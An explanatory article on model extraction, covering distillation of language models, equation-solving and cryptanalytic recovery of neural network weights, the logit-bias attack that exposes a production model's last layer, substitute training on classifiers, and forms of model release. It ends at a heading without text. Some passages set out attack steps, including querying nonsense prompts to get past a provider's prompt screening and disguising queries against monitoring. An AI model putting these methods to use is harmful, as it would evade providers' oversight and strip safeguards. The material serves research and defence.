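# Copying AI models through query access, and how public release spreads their capabilities

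## What it means to copy a model through its interface

Model extraction means recovering a machine-learning model's parameters, or building a working imitation of it, using only the inputs sent to it and the outputs it returns. Researchers have studied the problem since at least 2005, when the models were small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories such as spam and ordinary mail. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers on such attacks and the defences against them, dates most of the work to 2016 and later. Attention has since shifted to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Few organisations can afford to build one, but the companies that own them sell answers to almost anyone. If a copier publishes the copy, people who could not have built the original can run something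 close to it. How closely the copy matches the original depends on what the copier wanted and what the interface revealed.

The models discussed here are neural networks. A neural network has an architecture, which is the arrangement of its calculations, and weights (also called parameters), which are the numbers in those calculations that training adjusts. Large language models have billions of weights. A provider normally keeps the weights on its own servers and offers an interface, such as a chat window or an API (application programming interface), through which other people's software sends requests. Someone who can send inputs and see outputs, but cannot see the weights or code, has query access, also called black-box access. If they try to copy the deployed model, that model is called the target model and the imitation is called the substitute model. Providers count traffic in exchanges,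 each made up of a request and its response.

### What a user sees

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*, where *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Most users see only the resulting text.

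Some interfaces also return some of the model's token probabilities. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) described a setting that gave the logarithm of the probability of each token in an answer, along with up to five of the most likely alternatives at each position. In a later thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirmed that a request for twenty alternatives worked on GPT-4.1 nano, a small model. Twenty is a small fraction of a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, but even a few probabilities give a copier information that the text does not. If a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", the text shows only that the answer is right. Probabilities of 0.55 for Canberra and 0.40 for Sydney also show how close the model came to a wrong answer, and a copier can train a substitute to reproduce those probabilities.

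Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) defines this reasoning trace as a sequence (*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₖ, *a*) of intermediate steps *s* and a final answer *a*. Providers tend to hide the steps. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, API users can see how many reasoning tokens a model produced, pay for them and ask for a summary, but cannot read the tokens themselves. According to Anthropic's guide *Thinking*, Claude users get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field. The response also includes an encrypted copy of the full trace so that the conversation can continue, and several Claude models may refuse a request to write out their reasoning in the answer.

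Hiding the raw trace is a policy choice rather than a technical requirement. OpenAI publishes the weights of gpt-oss, and its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that host the model to return the raw trace by default, which OpenAI's own hosted models do not do. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* gives the commercial and safety reason for hiding traces: a trace can hold information that the final answer leaves out, which makes it especially valuable for training another model.

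A user sees the trace but not the weights, training data or code, and usually does not learn the model's architecture or size. Outsiders sometimes learn such facts anyway. Solaiman (2023) mentions in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that outsiders used a public testing tool to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind OpenAI's API.

### Three aims that can come apart

"Copying" a model can mean at least three things: recovering the target model's exact parameters, building a substitute that gives the same outputs as the target, or building one that does some task as well as the target does. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) drew these distinctions for classifiers, and most later work has kept them.

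For many networks, it is impossible to recover the exact parameters from outputs, because different weights can produce identical behaviour. Suppose one network has a single unit that multiplies its input by 2, replaces any negative result with zero, and multiplies what is left by 3. A second network multiplies by 4, does the same with negatives, and multiplies by 1.5. Both return 6*x* for every positive *x* and zero otherwise, so no query can tell them apart. Reordering the units inside a layer also leaves every output unchanged. Queries can therefore produce, at most, a substitute that agrees with the target on every possible input, whatever its weights, which Jagielski and colleagues call functional equivalence. Even this is a remote prospect for language models with billions of parameters. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues,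 2025) calls complete parameter recovery impractical at that scale, but notes that copiers can recover parts.

Fidelity measures the looser aim of matching outputs. It is the share of inputs, drawn from some chosen distribution, on which the substitute and the target give the same answer, whether or not that answer is right. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model's answer is correct. Someone who wants a useful substitute will care only about accuracy.

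Suppose a target answers ten yes-or-no questions and gets the first eight right and the last two wrong. Three substitutes then sit the same test:

| Model | Wrong on questions | Accuracy | Fidelity to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 9, 10 | 80% | – |
| Substitute A | 9, 10 | 80% | 100% |
| Substitute B | 1, 2 | 80% | 60% |
| Substitute C | none | 100% | 80% |

A and B have the same score as the target, but only A behaves like it. C is a better model but a worse copy. A copier must choose whether to reproduce the target's mistakes or correct them, and Jagielski and colleagues connect this choice to motive. A thief who wants a free version of a paid service has no use for the mistakes. Someone who plans a further attack, such as finding inputs that fool the target, needs a substitute that makes the same mistakes, which they can then study with full access to its weights.

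Fidelity is harder to define for a language model than for a classifier. Two good answers to the same question may have hardly a sentence in common, and the same model may give both on different occasions. Researchers who train language models on each other's outputs therefore mostly report task performance. This measure is also the most directly relevant to the spread of capability, since a person who wants working code or a correct proof does not care whether the model repeats the target's mistakes on other tasks. But tests cover only some tasks, so a substitute that equals its target on a set of school mathematics problems may perform much worse than the target on anything the test leaves out.

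Weight theft and training-data extraction both resemble extraction by query. Someone who steals the weight files has the original model and doesn't need to train a copy. According to Solaiman, the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked in 2022, twelve days after its maker first offered it as a hosted service. Training-data extraction uses prompts to make a model repeat passages it memorised in training, so it yields pieces of data rather than a model. Zhao and colleagues count it as a form of model extraction, while Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, put the two in separate classes according to what the attacker obtains. Separating them is more useful here because a leaked passage harms the people it describes or belongs to without giving anyone a new capability.

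### How answers become a second model

Zhao and colleagues describe the usual procedure as having three phases. The copier writes or gathers prompts, sends them to the target and stores the responses, then trains a substitute on the prompt-response pairs. The copier usually starts with a model that already handles language well, rather than an untrained network, and uses the target's outputs to improve it.

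Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. The model that produces the outputs (the target) is called the teacher, and the model trained on them (the substitute) is called the student.

Supervised fine-tuning takes a model that already has general training and trains it further on pairs of prompts and desired answers. Each step adjusts the weights to make the desired answer a little more probable.

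In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and receives a score for each. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

A reward model is a separate model that supplies such scores. It is often trained on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. It replaces human graders, who could not score answers as fast as training produces them.

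A teacher's outputs can be used to train a student in three ways. They can be example answers, which the student learns to imitate through supervised fine-tuning, along with the teacher's reasoning where the interface shows it. They can be grades of the student's own answers, which replace a reward model's scores in reinforcement learning. They can also be new tasks, such as questions, exercises or programming problems, for the student to practise on.

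All three appear in recent accounts of copying, most of which come from parties with a stake in the matter. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and describes researchers who had American models answer questions and write code as training material. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* quotes Anthropic's list of what the Chinese company DeepSeek allegedly asked of Claude, which includes rubric-based grading tasks that made Claude work as a reward model. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter from OpenAI to a US House committee about pipelines that combine "synthetic-data generation" with data cleaning and preference optimisation. Synthetic data can mean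 invented questions as well as answers to existing ones.

The difference matters when judging how much a copier gained. An example answer may contain thousands of tokens written by the teacher, while a grade may be a single number about something the student wrote, but each counts as one exchange. Grades and tasks should also leave fewer of the teacher's turns of phrase in the student, which would make this kind of copying harder to detect afterwards.

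Distillation is an ordinary technique that AI companies use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges this, and also accuses three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges through fraudulent accounts. Companies and officials call such distillation "illicit" or "adversarial", though the training works the same way with or without permission. A more neutral term is "unauthorised distillation", meaning distillation against the provider's terms.

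### Forms of release

How much an outsider can copy, and how much they need to, depends on how the developer released the model. Solaiman arranges the release options on a gradient with six levels, from fully closed to fully open. A slightly different division is convenient for discussing copying.

| Form of release | What an outsider can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing directly; outsiders may not know the model exists | Decide everything |
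| Restricted release | Query the model, or certain of its abilities, if approved | Choose users, watch them, withdraw access |
| Public interface | Query the model on the provider's terms; sometimes fine-tune it on the provider's servers | Log traffic, limit its rate, filter it, close accounts |
| Open weights | Download, run, examine, alter and pass on the model | Publish advice or a newer version |
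| Fully open | All of that, and also study the training data and rebuild the model from the code | The same |

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that people commonly use "open-source" both for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and for fully open models, whose developers also publish the training data and code. The weights are enough for someone who wants to use a capability.

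A provider that offers a model only through an interface can maintain safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make the model refuse or block dangerous requests, and can act against people who try to get round them. This is the reasoning behind structured access, an idea that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits to Shevlane. The developer supplies capabilities through a controlled interface so that it can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. Once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards on their own machines. Solaiman saw it as an advantage of API access that it was unlikely to lead to a modified version of the model. Copying by query can weaken that advantage, because a good enough substitute is a modified version that the provider never released and cannot recall.

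A well-known early attempt to manage release ended with open weights. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in four sizes from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the company published only the smallest at first because it feared people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. It published the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the largest in November. In the meantime it restricted the larger models to selected research partners, who could work with them under a legal agreement or through a secure interface.

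Researchers had nine months to study misuse and detection, but OpenAI did not remain the only group with the capability. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich built a replica and decided against publishing it, while a group of students at Brown University published a similar model. In its November announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that "motivated actors can replicate language models without model release". These groups could rebuild GPT-2 without querying it because OpenAI had already described the method and published smaller versions. A rival model's resemblance to an earlier one is therefore not in itself evidence of copying. The capability lag, which is the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its appearance in a more widely available one, can shrink for several reasons at once.

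### The chain from query to public use

For copying by query to spread a capability to the public, four things have to happen in order:

1. Someone queries a closed model and collects its outputs.
2. They train a second model on those outputs, and it acquires some of the target's abilities.
3. They publish the second model's weights.
4. People without the means to train such a model download it and put it to use.

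Any of these steps can fail. A provider may detect the queries and block them, or the student may learn to imitate the teacher's style without gaining its capabilities. A copier who has paid for millions of exchanges may prefer to sell access to the resulting model and keep the weights private. Published weights are of little use to someone who cannot run them. Solaiman observed that ordinary personal hardware is unlikely to support large models, although companies and public bodies were building infrastructure that others could use.

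Evidence for one link does little to establish the next. A provider's logs can show that an account sent a hundred thousand suspicious requests, but not what the account holder did with the replies. A high test score shows that an open-weight model is capable, but not where the capability came from, since its developers may have had good data and engineers of their own. To attribute the spread of a capability to copying, we would need to know how the same model would have turned out without the teacher's answers, which only a controlled experiment can measure directly.

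## Mathematical results on recovering a model from its answers

An outsider can calculate the exact parameters of a simple model from a handful of answers. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed this for the commercial prediction services of the time, which hosted small models and returned a probability with each answer.

Logistic regression is the easiest case. The model sorts inputs into two classes. It takes a list of *d* numbers, **x** = (*x*₁, …, *x*_d), and returns the probability *p* = σ(**w**·**x** + *β*), where **w** contains one weight for each number, *β* is a constant, and σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)) maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Anyone who sees *p* can compute the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which equal **w**·**x** + *β*. Each answer therefore gives a linear equation in *d* + 1 unknowns, and *d* + 1 queries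 are enough to recover the model, provided that no equation follows from the others.

Take a model with two inputs, **w** = (1.5, −2) and *β* = 0.5. The copier knows none of these numbers and sends three queries:

| Query | Returned *p* | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | *β* = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.881 | 2.0 | *w*₁ + *β* = 2.0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.182 | −1.5 | *w*₂ + *β* = −1.5 |

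Subtraction gives *w*₁ = 1.5 and *w*₂ = −2, so the copier now has the whole model. The number of queries depends only on the number of inputs, not on the amount of training data. In tests on public data sets, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and at most 113, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices.

They also ran the attack on live services, targeting models they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's. On Amazon's service, copying each model took between 278 and 1,485 queries and cost 3 to 15 cents in total. Each copy agreed with its target on every input they tested. Some of the queries were used to work out how Amazon processed inputs before passing them to the model.

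BigML, another service, sold access to decision trees, which apply a series of tests to an input until it reaches a "leaf" with a label and a confidence score. A tree's output jumps between fixed values, so the tree can't be recovered by solving equations. But the confidence score identifies the leaf. By changing one feature at a time and watching for a new score, the researchers recovered a 26-leaf credit-scoring tree in 1,150 queries, which took about ten minutes.

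A small neural network with 20 hidden units took more work to copy. It had 2,225 unknowns and no simple solution, so the researchers fitted a substitute numerically. The substitute agreed with the target on 98.2% of test inputs with 1,112 queries and on 99.96% with 11,125.

A provider can make copying harder by returning the label without the probability. A copier can still search along a line between two inputs for the point where the label flips, because **w**·**x** + *β* is zero there. For the logistic regressions, an older line-search method needed about 2,050 queries on average, which is about fifty times as many as equation solving but still few enough to make copying easy at these sizes.

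### Bends in a neural network

Larger networks leak information through the shape of the function they compute. In many of them, each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and replaces a negative result with zero. That last step is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. As long as no neuron switches between zero and a positive value, the network's output is a linear function of its input. When a neuron switches, the slope changes abruptly.

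Suppose a network contains the neuron max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 4) and multiplies its output by 3. The neuron adds nothing on one side of the line 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ = 4 and adds 6*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ − 12 on the other. A copier who slightly changes the input on each side of the line finds that the output's slope differs by (6, −3), which is proportional to the neuron's weights, (2, −1). The position of the line then gives the bias. The overall scale stays unknown, but this doesn't matter because the next layer's weights can compensate for it.

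The neuron's sign matters because a wrong guess produces a different function. If *z* is the neuron's weighted sum plus bias, max(0, *z*) and max(0, −*z*) bend at the same place and their slopes change by the same amount, so the copier can't tell from the bend alone on which side the neuron is active.

At the Crypto conference in 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov presented an attack that recovers the first hidden layer in this way, strips it off, and repeats the process on the next. The number of queries grew only polynomially, meaning as a fixed power of the network's size. The attack's main weakness, according to Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, was that it found the signs by trying every combination in a layer, so each extra neuron doubled the work. The 2020 team could handle at most three hidden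 layers, with a few tens of neurons in each layer after the first.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced the exhaustive search with a test they call a neuron wiggle. The copier starts at a bend and makes a small change to the input, chosen to affect one neuron much more than the rest. The change reaches the output if that neuron is active on that side of the bend, and the ReLU blocks it otherwise. The copier then compares the result with that of a wiggle in the opposite direction. Because other neurons add noise, the copier repeats the test at about 200 bends and decides from a statistical analysis of the results.

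The researchers tested their method for finding the signs on a network with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights, trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. Exhaustive search would have meant trying up to 2²⁵⁶ combinations per layer. The method found all the signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. The experiment tested only the sign-finding step, not the extraction of the whole network from scratch. According to *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026), other researchers first demonstrated the complete process on trained networks at Eurocrypt 2026, still with access to the raw output scores.

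These attacks make strong assumptions. The network must use ReLUs or similar activation functions with sharp corners, because the attacks work by finding those corners and a smooth function has none. The copier must be able to change inputs by tiny amounts and read the outputs to high precision. Canales-Martínez and colleagues assume exact arithmetic in their analysis, but found 64-bit numbers sufficient in practice. No method can be efficient against every network. Jagielski and colleagues constructed networks in which some behaviour appears only in a tiny fraction of the input space, and a copier needs a number of queries exponential in the network's width to find it. "Polynomial time" in this literature therefore applies only to networks without such hard-to-find behaviour.

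### Recovery from labels alone

Many classifiers return only a label, such as "dog" or "cat", so a copier can't measure slopes as the earlier attacks did. The copier can still find points on the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the label changes, by searching for inputs where the label flips. The boundary is made of flat pieces and bends wherever a hidden neuron switches on or off. The copier can work out the direction of the flat piece on each side of a bend and group the bends that belong to the same neuron. Enough bends determine the neuron's weights, again up to sign.

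Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, presented at Eurocrypt in 2025, gave a polynomial-time method for recovering a full network when the copier sees only the predicted labels. To find a neuron's sign, meaning the side of a bend on which it is active, the copier walks along the decision boundary in both directions from a known bend until a neuron in a later layer switches on or off. The switch tends to come sooner on the side where the target neuron is active. One walk is weak evidence, so the copier repeats the test from many starting points. Ito and colleagues report that the method needs about 100 per neuron in the first layer and about 1,000 in later ones.

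They also point out that the 2025 tests on trained networks were not black-box, because the program read the network's internal state to tell which neuron had switched. A real copier couldn't do that. A later version of the work included a black-box demonstration, but on a network whose designers had set its weights by hand.

Ito and colleagues find a neuron's sign without the walk. When a neuron is active, its weights contribute to the direction of the decision boundary on that side of the bend. The copier has already measured the boundary's direction on both sides, so a statistical comparison of those directions with the neuron's weights gives the sign without new queries. On a network trained to read handwritten digits, with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, this method used 50 bends per neuron and got the sign right for 506 of the 510 neurons tested in layers two to five. The walking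 method got 337 right with the same bends, even though it also had error-free readings of the network's internal state along the way. Both methods started from exact values for the bends and the earlier layers, which a real copier would have to estimate.

For the complete attack, the researchers used much smaller networks, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on images of digits or clothing. The substitutes gave the same label as the target on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs, and the researchers believe this is the first fully black-box extraction of trained deep networks from labels. A six-layer network has roughly 14,000 parameters. The attack on each network collected 400,000 bends, and locating each bend takes many queries. The random inputs were numerical noise rather than pictures, so the 98% figure measures agreement across the input space, and agreement on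 real images could be higher or lower.

Depth was the main difficulty because errors in the early layers carry over into later ones, and some neurons are almost never active at the places where the copier needs to see them. The attack also assumes that the copier knows the number of layers and neurons in advance and can submit any input. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses the case where the architecture is unknown.

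### The last layer of a language model

None of this carries over to a commercial language model, but such a model has a different weakness in its final step. The model first condenses the text so far into a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the hidden width, typically a few thousand. The last layer then multiplies this list by a matrix **W** to produce one logit for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary, often about 100,000. Every vector of logits is therefore a linear combination of the *h* columns of **W**, even though the vector has *l* entries.

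For example, a toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens might have a matrix **W** with columns (1, 0, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1, −1). Every answer is a multiple of the first column plus a multiple of the second. If an answer begins (2, 3, …), the multiples must be 2 and 3, so the other two logits must be 7 and −1. Two answers that aren't multiples of each other are enough to describe all possible answers, so a third adds no information.

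The rank of a collection of vectors is the number of independent vectors in it. As an outsider gathers logit vectors from random prompts, the rank rises with each one until it reaches the model's width, *h*. Rounding errors blur the stopping point, so in practice the outsider computes the collection's singular values, which measure how much it varies in each independent direction, and looks for a sudden drop. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested this on six models with public weights and got the width right to within one for five of them. For the sixth, the small GPT-2, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

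The copier can also use the same vectors to recover the last layer, **W**, multiplied by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix **G**. The earlier layers could undo any such multiplication without changing the outputs, so for a standard architecture the copier cannot recover **W** exactly from the logits.

The researchers knew of no provider that returned the full list of logits. But OpenAI and Google let users see the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens and add a bias to any token's logit, a feature meant for steering the output. A copier could combine the two to recover the logits. Suppose the interface shows the top five tokens. The copier adds a large bias *B* to four unlikely tokens, which pushes them into the top five beside the token *R* that would normally come first. If *y* is the log-probability shown and *z* the logit, then *z*ᵢ − *z*_R = *y*ᵢ − *y*_R − *B* for each of the four.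 Repeating this across the vocabulary recovers every logit, apart from a shared constant that doesn't affect the probabilities.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five of its models. They found the width of all five, which OpenAI confirmed. They extracted the last layer of only two and estimated the cost of doing so for the others.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
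|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The prices are low because each query is only a few tokens long. But the work takes many queries, up to 2 million for ada's width and up to 40 million for either version of GPT-3.5, so a provider that counted requests could have noticed them.

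Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently discovered the same weakness and reported it in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They concluded that the true width was probably 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would push the estimate up. The first reason is weak, since babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, which is not a power of two. OpenAI asked Carlini's team not to publish its figures for GPT-3.5, so their paper can't show whether 4,096 is correct.

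Finlayson and colleagues also found that, because of the low rank, someone who has collected *h* independent outputs needs only about *h* of the logits in any new answer to calculate the rest. They estimate that for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, this cuts the number of API calls needed for a full output from 20,000 to 800. This matters more to a copier than learning the width, because full outputs are better than text alone for training a substitute. Once one person has done the preparatory work, others can reuse it.

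After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One of several changes the researchers suggest is to refuse any request that combines a logit bias with log-probabilities, which would make the attack about ten times more expensive but would not stop it. A copier could still raise a token's bias until the model just starts to choose that token, which shows how far its logit was below the highest one. The researchers' best method without log-probabilities took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query with them. Finlayson and colleagues agree that removing the bias feature would work, because nobody knows how to recover full outputs without it, but customers use the feature to block unwanted words and control text. Finlayson and colleagues would rather providers left the leak open, since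 outsiders can use it to check whether a company has quietly changed its model.

### Structure across whole sequences

The width of the last layer limits what a model can do with the next token, but not obviously what it can do over a whole paragraph. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for a limit of this second kind. They built a table in which each row is a beginning of a text, each column is a possible continuation together with one more token, and each entry is the logit the model gives that token after that beginning and continuation. For a range of open models, a table of much lower rank closely approximated the real one, and the approximation stayed equally good as they enlarged the table. The pattern was missing in untrained models and appeared early in training.

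If the table has low rank, the row for one prompt is roughly a weighted sum of the rows for other prompts. Golowich and colleagues used this to generate coherent continuations of a prompt without sending it to the model. They queried OLMo-1b, a small open model, only on nonsense prompts and combined the answers with the right weights. A provider that screens prompts for dangerous requests would therefore have seen only the nonsense prompts.

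*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), by the same researchers, turns the observation into a theorem about copying. If a model's tables are close enough to low rank, and the copier can query the logits after any text, a polynomial-time algorithm can produce a substitute whose distribution over texts is close to the target's, without recovering any of the original weights. A simplified version of the algorithm, run on a tiny model trained on children's stories, produced lines such as "there was a big house, where a family lived in the house".

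The proof requires the ability to choose queries. Even models of rank 2 can encode a puzzle called noisy parity, in which someone secretly picks positions in a string of bits. You see random strings, each labeled odd or even according to the sum of the bits in those positions, but some of the labels are wrong. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method can find the positions when the strings are long, so passively collected samples are not enough in the worst case.

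The theorem counts a model as close enough to low rank only if the error of the approximation falls as a high power of the rank. On OLMo2-1b, Golowich and colleagues found that the error fell roughly as the rank to the power of −0.1, so doubling the rank reduced the error by only about 7%. The theorem requires each doubling to cut the error by more than half. It therefore gives no guarantee for the models they measured, though the algorithm may work better than its proof guarantees.

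It also requires the full set of logits, which commercial interfaces don't normally return. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) addresses the more realistic case in which the copier sees only the *K* most likely tokens. It argues that the earlier attacks show what particular algorithms can extract, but don't establish what can be learned from such an interface in principle.

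### Can a provider spot the copier from the queries?

These attacks rely on carefully chosen queries, so a provider could try to stop them by running statistical tests on each client's queries and cutting off anyone who looks suspicious. In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, Karchmer (2022) studied defences that do only this. He proved that, for models no more complicated than a decision tree of moderate size, no efficient defence of this kind can both let ordinary customers through and stop copiers.

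The proof assumes that the noisy parity puzzle is hard, an assumption known in cryptography as learning parity with noise. Karchmer needs a strong version, in which even algorithms that run in somewhat less than exponential time fail. The copier uses a secret parity puzzle to disguise each query, so the queries look random to anyone without the secret. The copier knows the secret and can decode the answers. A defence that could tell the disguised queries from random ones would be able to solve the puzzle.

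The theorem covers small models and the worst case, so it doesn't show that anyone can disguise the queries needed to copy a language model. Besides monitoring queries, a provider can check customers' identities, limit how much they may ask or alter the answers. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) treats this last defence as a procedure that sometimes returns a wrong label at random. It proves that the defence raises the number of queries needed by only a logarithmic factor if the copier can choose queries freely. When the errors are independent, the copier can repeat a query and take the majority answer.

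### The distance to a full copy

Carlini and colleagues list several reasons the ReLU attacks fail on production language models. The input is a string of tokens, so a copier cannot change it by a tiny amount to measure a slope. Most of these models use smooth functions instead of ReLUs and include components, such as attention, that the attacks can't handle. The interfaces round their outputs, and the models are orders of magnitude larger than any that researchers have extracted.

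The last-layer attack avoids these obstacles but recovers only one layer. In a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, that layer has about 410 million parameters. Models of this width usually have around 7 billion parameters in total, according to Finlayson and colleagues, so the layer would be about 6% of the model. The share tends to shrink in bigger models, because the inner layers grow with the square of the width and the last layer grows only in proportion to it. Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for reaching the layer beneath, since everything below the last layer is nonlinear.

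They also saw no immediate practical use for the recovered layer, and left open whether attacks like theirs add to the threat providers already face from distillation. On present evidence, such attacks add little. A competitor who learns a model's width gets a clue to its size but still has to obtain its abilities another way, and the model's ordinary answers are a far richer source of them.

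## Experiments in copying image and text classifiers

Most copiers use substitute training, in which they train a new model on the target's ordinary answers instead of trying to calculate its weights. To copy a classifier, they gather inputs, collect the target's labels for them and train a substitute on the pairs. They then use the substitute to choose more inputs and repeat the process.

Researchers learned how to copy models through queries by experimenting on image and text classifiers, mostly between 2016 and 2023. These classifiers were far smaller than the language models of 2026, but the researchers had usually trained them themselves and could measure exactly how closely each copy matched the original.

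### Choosing what to ask

The copier usually chooses new inputs by querying the target on those where the substitute's prediction is least certain. This rule comes from active learning, a branch of machine learning that studies how to choose which examples to label when only a limited number can be labelled. Suppose a substitute gives one photograph a probability of 0.98 for "dog" and 0.01 for "wolf", and gives another 0.48 and 0.46. The target's label for the first photograph will probably confirm the substitute's prediction. The copier sends the second because its label will shift the substitute's boundary between dogs and wolves. Oliynyk and colleagues list several attacks that use this rule or close relatives of it.

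Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, generated new inputs instead. For each input **x** that the target had labelled *y*, they computed **x**′ = **x** + *λ* · sgn(∂*F*_y/∂**x**), where *F*_y is the substitute's output for label *y* and *λ* is a small step. In an image, this moves each pixel slightly in the direction that raises *F*_y. They wanted more labels along the directions in which the output changes fastest. Each round doubles the collection, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds. By extending only a random sample in later rounds, they could run ten rounds with 3,600 queries instead of 102,400. They had also tried random noise as queries, but the substitutes learned nothing from it.

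Querying uncertain cases can backfire when the copier doesn't know what the target is for. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) chose queries from large collections of general photographs, most of which had nothing to do with the target's task. The images the target was unsure about were mostly irrelevant ones, so choosing images on which it was confident worked better. In one test on bird species, this method needed 10,000 queries to reach the accuracy that random choice reached with 60,000. But the collection in that test included the target's training images, and without them the gains over random choice were small.

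### Copies of image classifiers

Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits to MetaMind, an online service that trained models for its customers. The service trained a network that returned only labels. To copy this network, they drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and expanded them to 6,400 queries. The substitute classified 67% of the standard test images correctly, while MetaMind reported about 95% for the target. A substitute that started from 150 of the standard test images reached 81%.

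These copies would work poorly as free digit classifiers, but Papernot and colleagues wanted them for finding inputs that fool the target. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defences, notes that substitutes built for this purpose classify much less accurately than those built to replace the target. According to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), this way of generating queries has succeeded only on small data sets.

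Orekondy and colleagues wanted copies that could replace the original models. They trained four target models, one each for recognising 256 kinds of object, 200 bird species, 67 kinds of indoor scene and five stages of diabetic eye disease. To copy them, they used no knowledge of the task or the meaning of the labels. They sent 60,000 random photographs from ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million images, and trained a network on the probabilities the target returned. The copies reached between 82% and 96% of their targets' accuracy.

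The bird result is the most surprising because the copier's queries included almost no pictures of the birds in the test. Only about 1% of the 200 species appear among ImageNet's categories. The copy still identified 68.0% of the test birds, compared with 76.5% for the target. This is probably because the target's probabilities for an unrelated picture still depend on the colours, shapes and textures it uses to tell birds apart. If a photograph of a striped cushion gets a high score for one species of sparrow, the copy learns something about how the target recognises that sparrow.

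When the copier could query each target with the target's own training images, the copies reached between 92% and 105% of the target's accuracy. The copy of the object classifier was more accurate than its target (82.6% against 78.8%). Orekondy and colleagues attribute this to training on probabilities, which makes a network less likely to become overconfident.

The researchers also copied a commercial service that describes faces, for about $30 in queries. The copies reached 76% to 82% of the service's performance. They had no access to the service's test data, so they made their own by collecting the service's answers on about 5,000 images and screening them by hand. The score therefore partly measures agreement with the service rather than correctness.

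In the conference version of their paper, Orekondy and colleagues (2019) add that the method that worked well for Tramèr's team on small models did no better than chance on theirs.

### Copies of text classifiers

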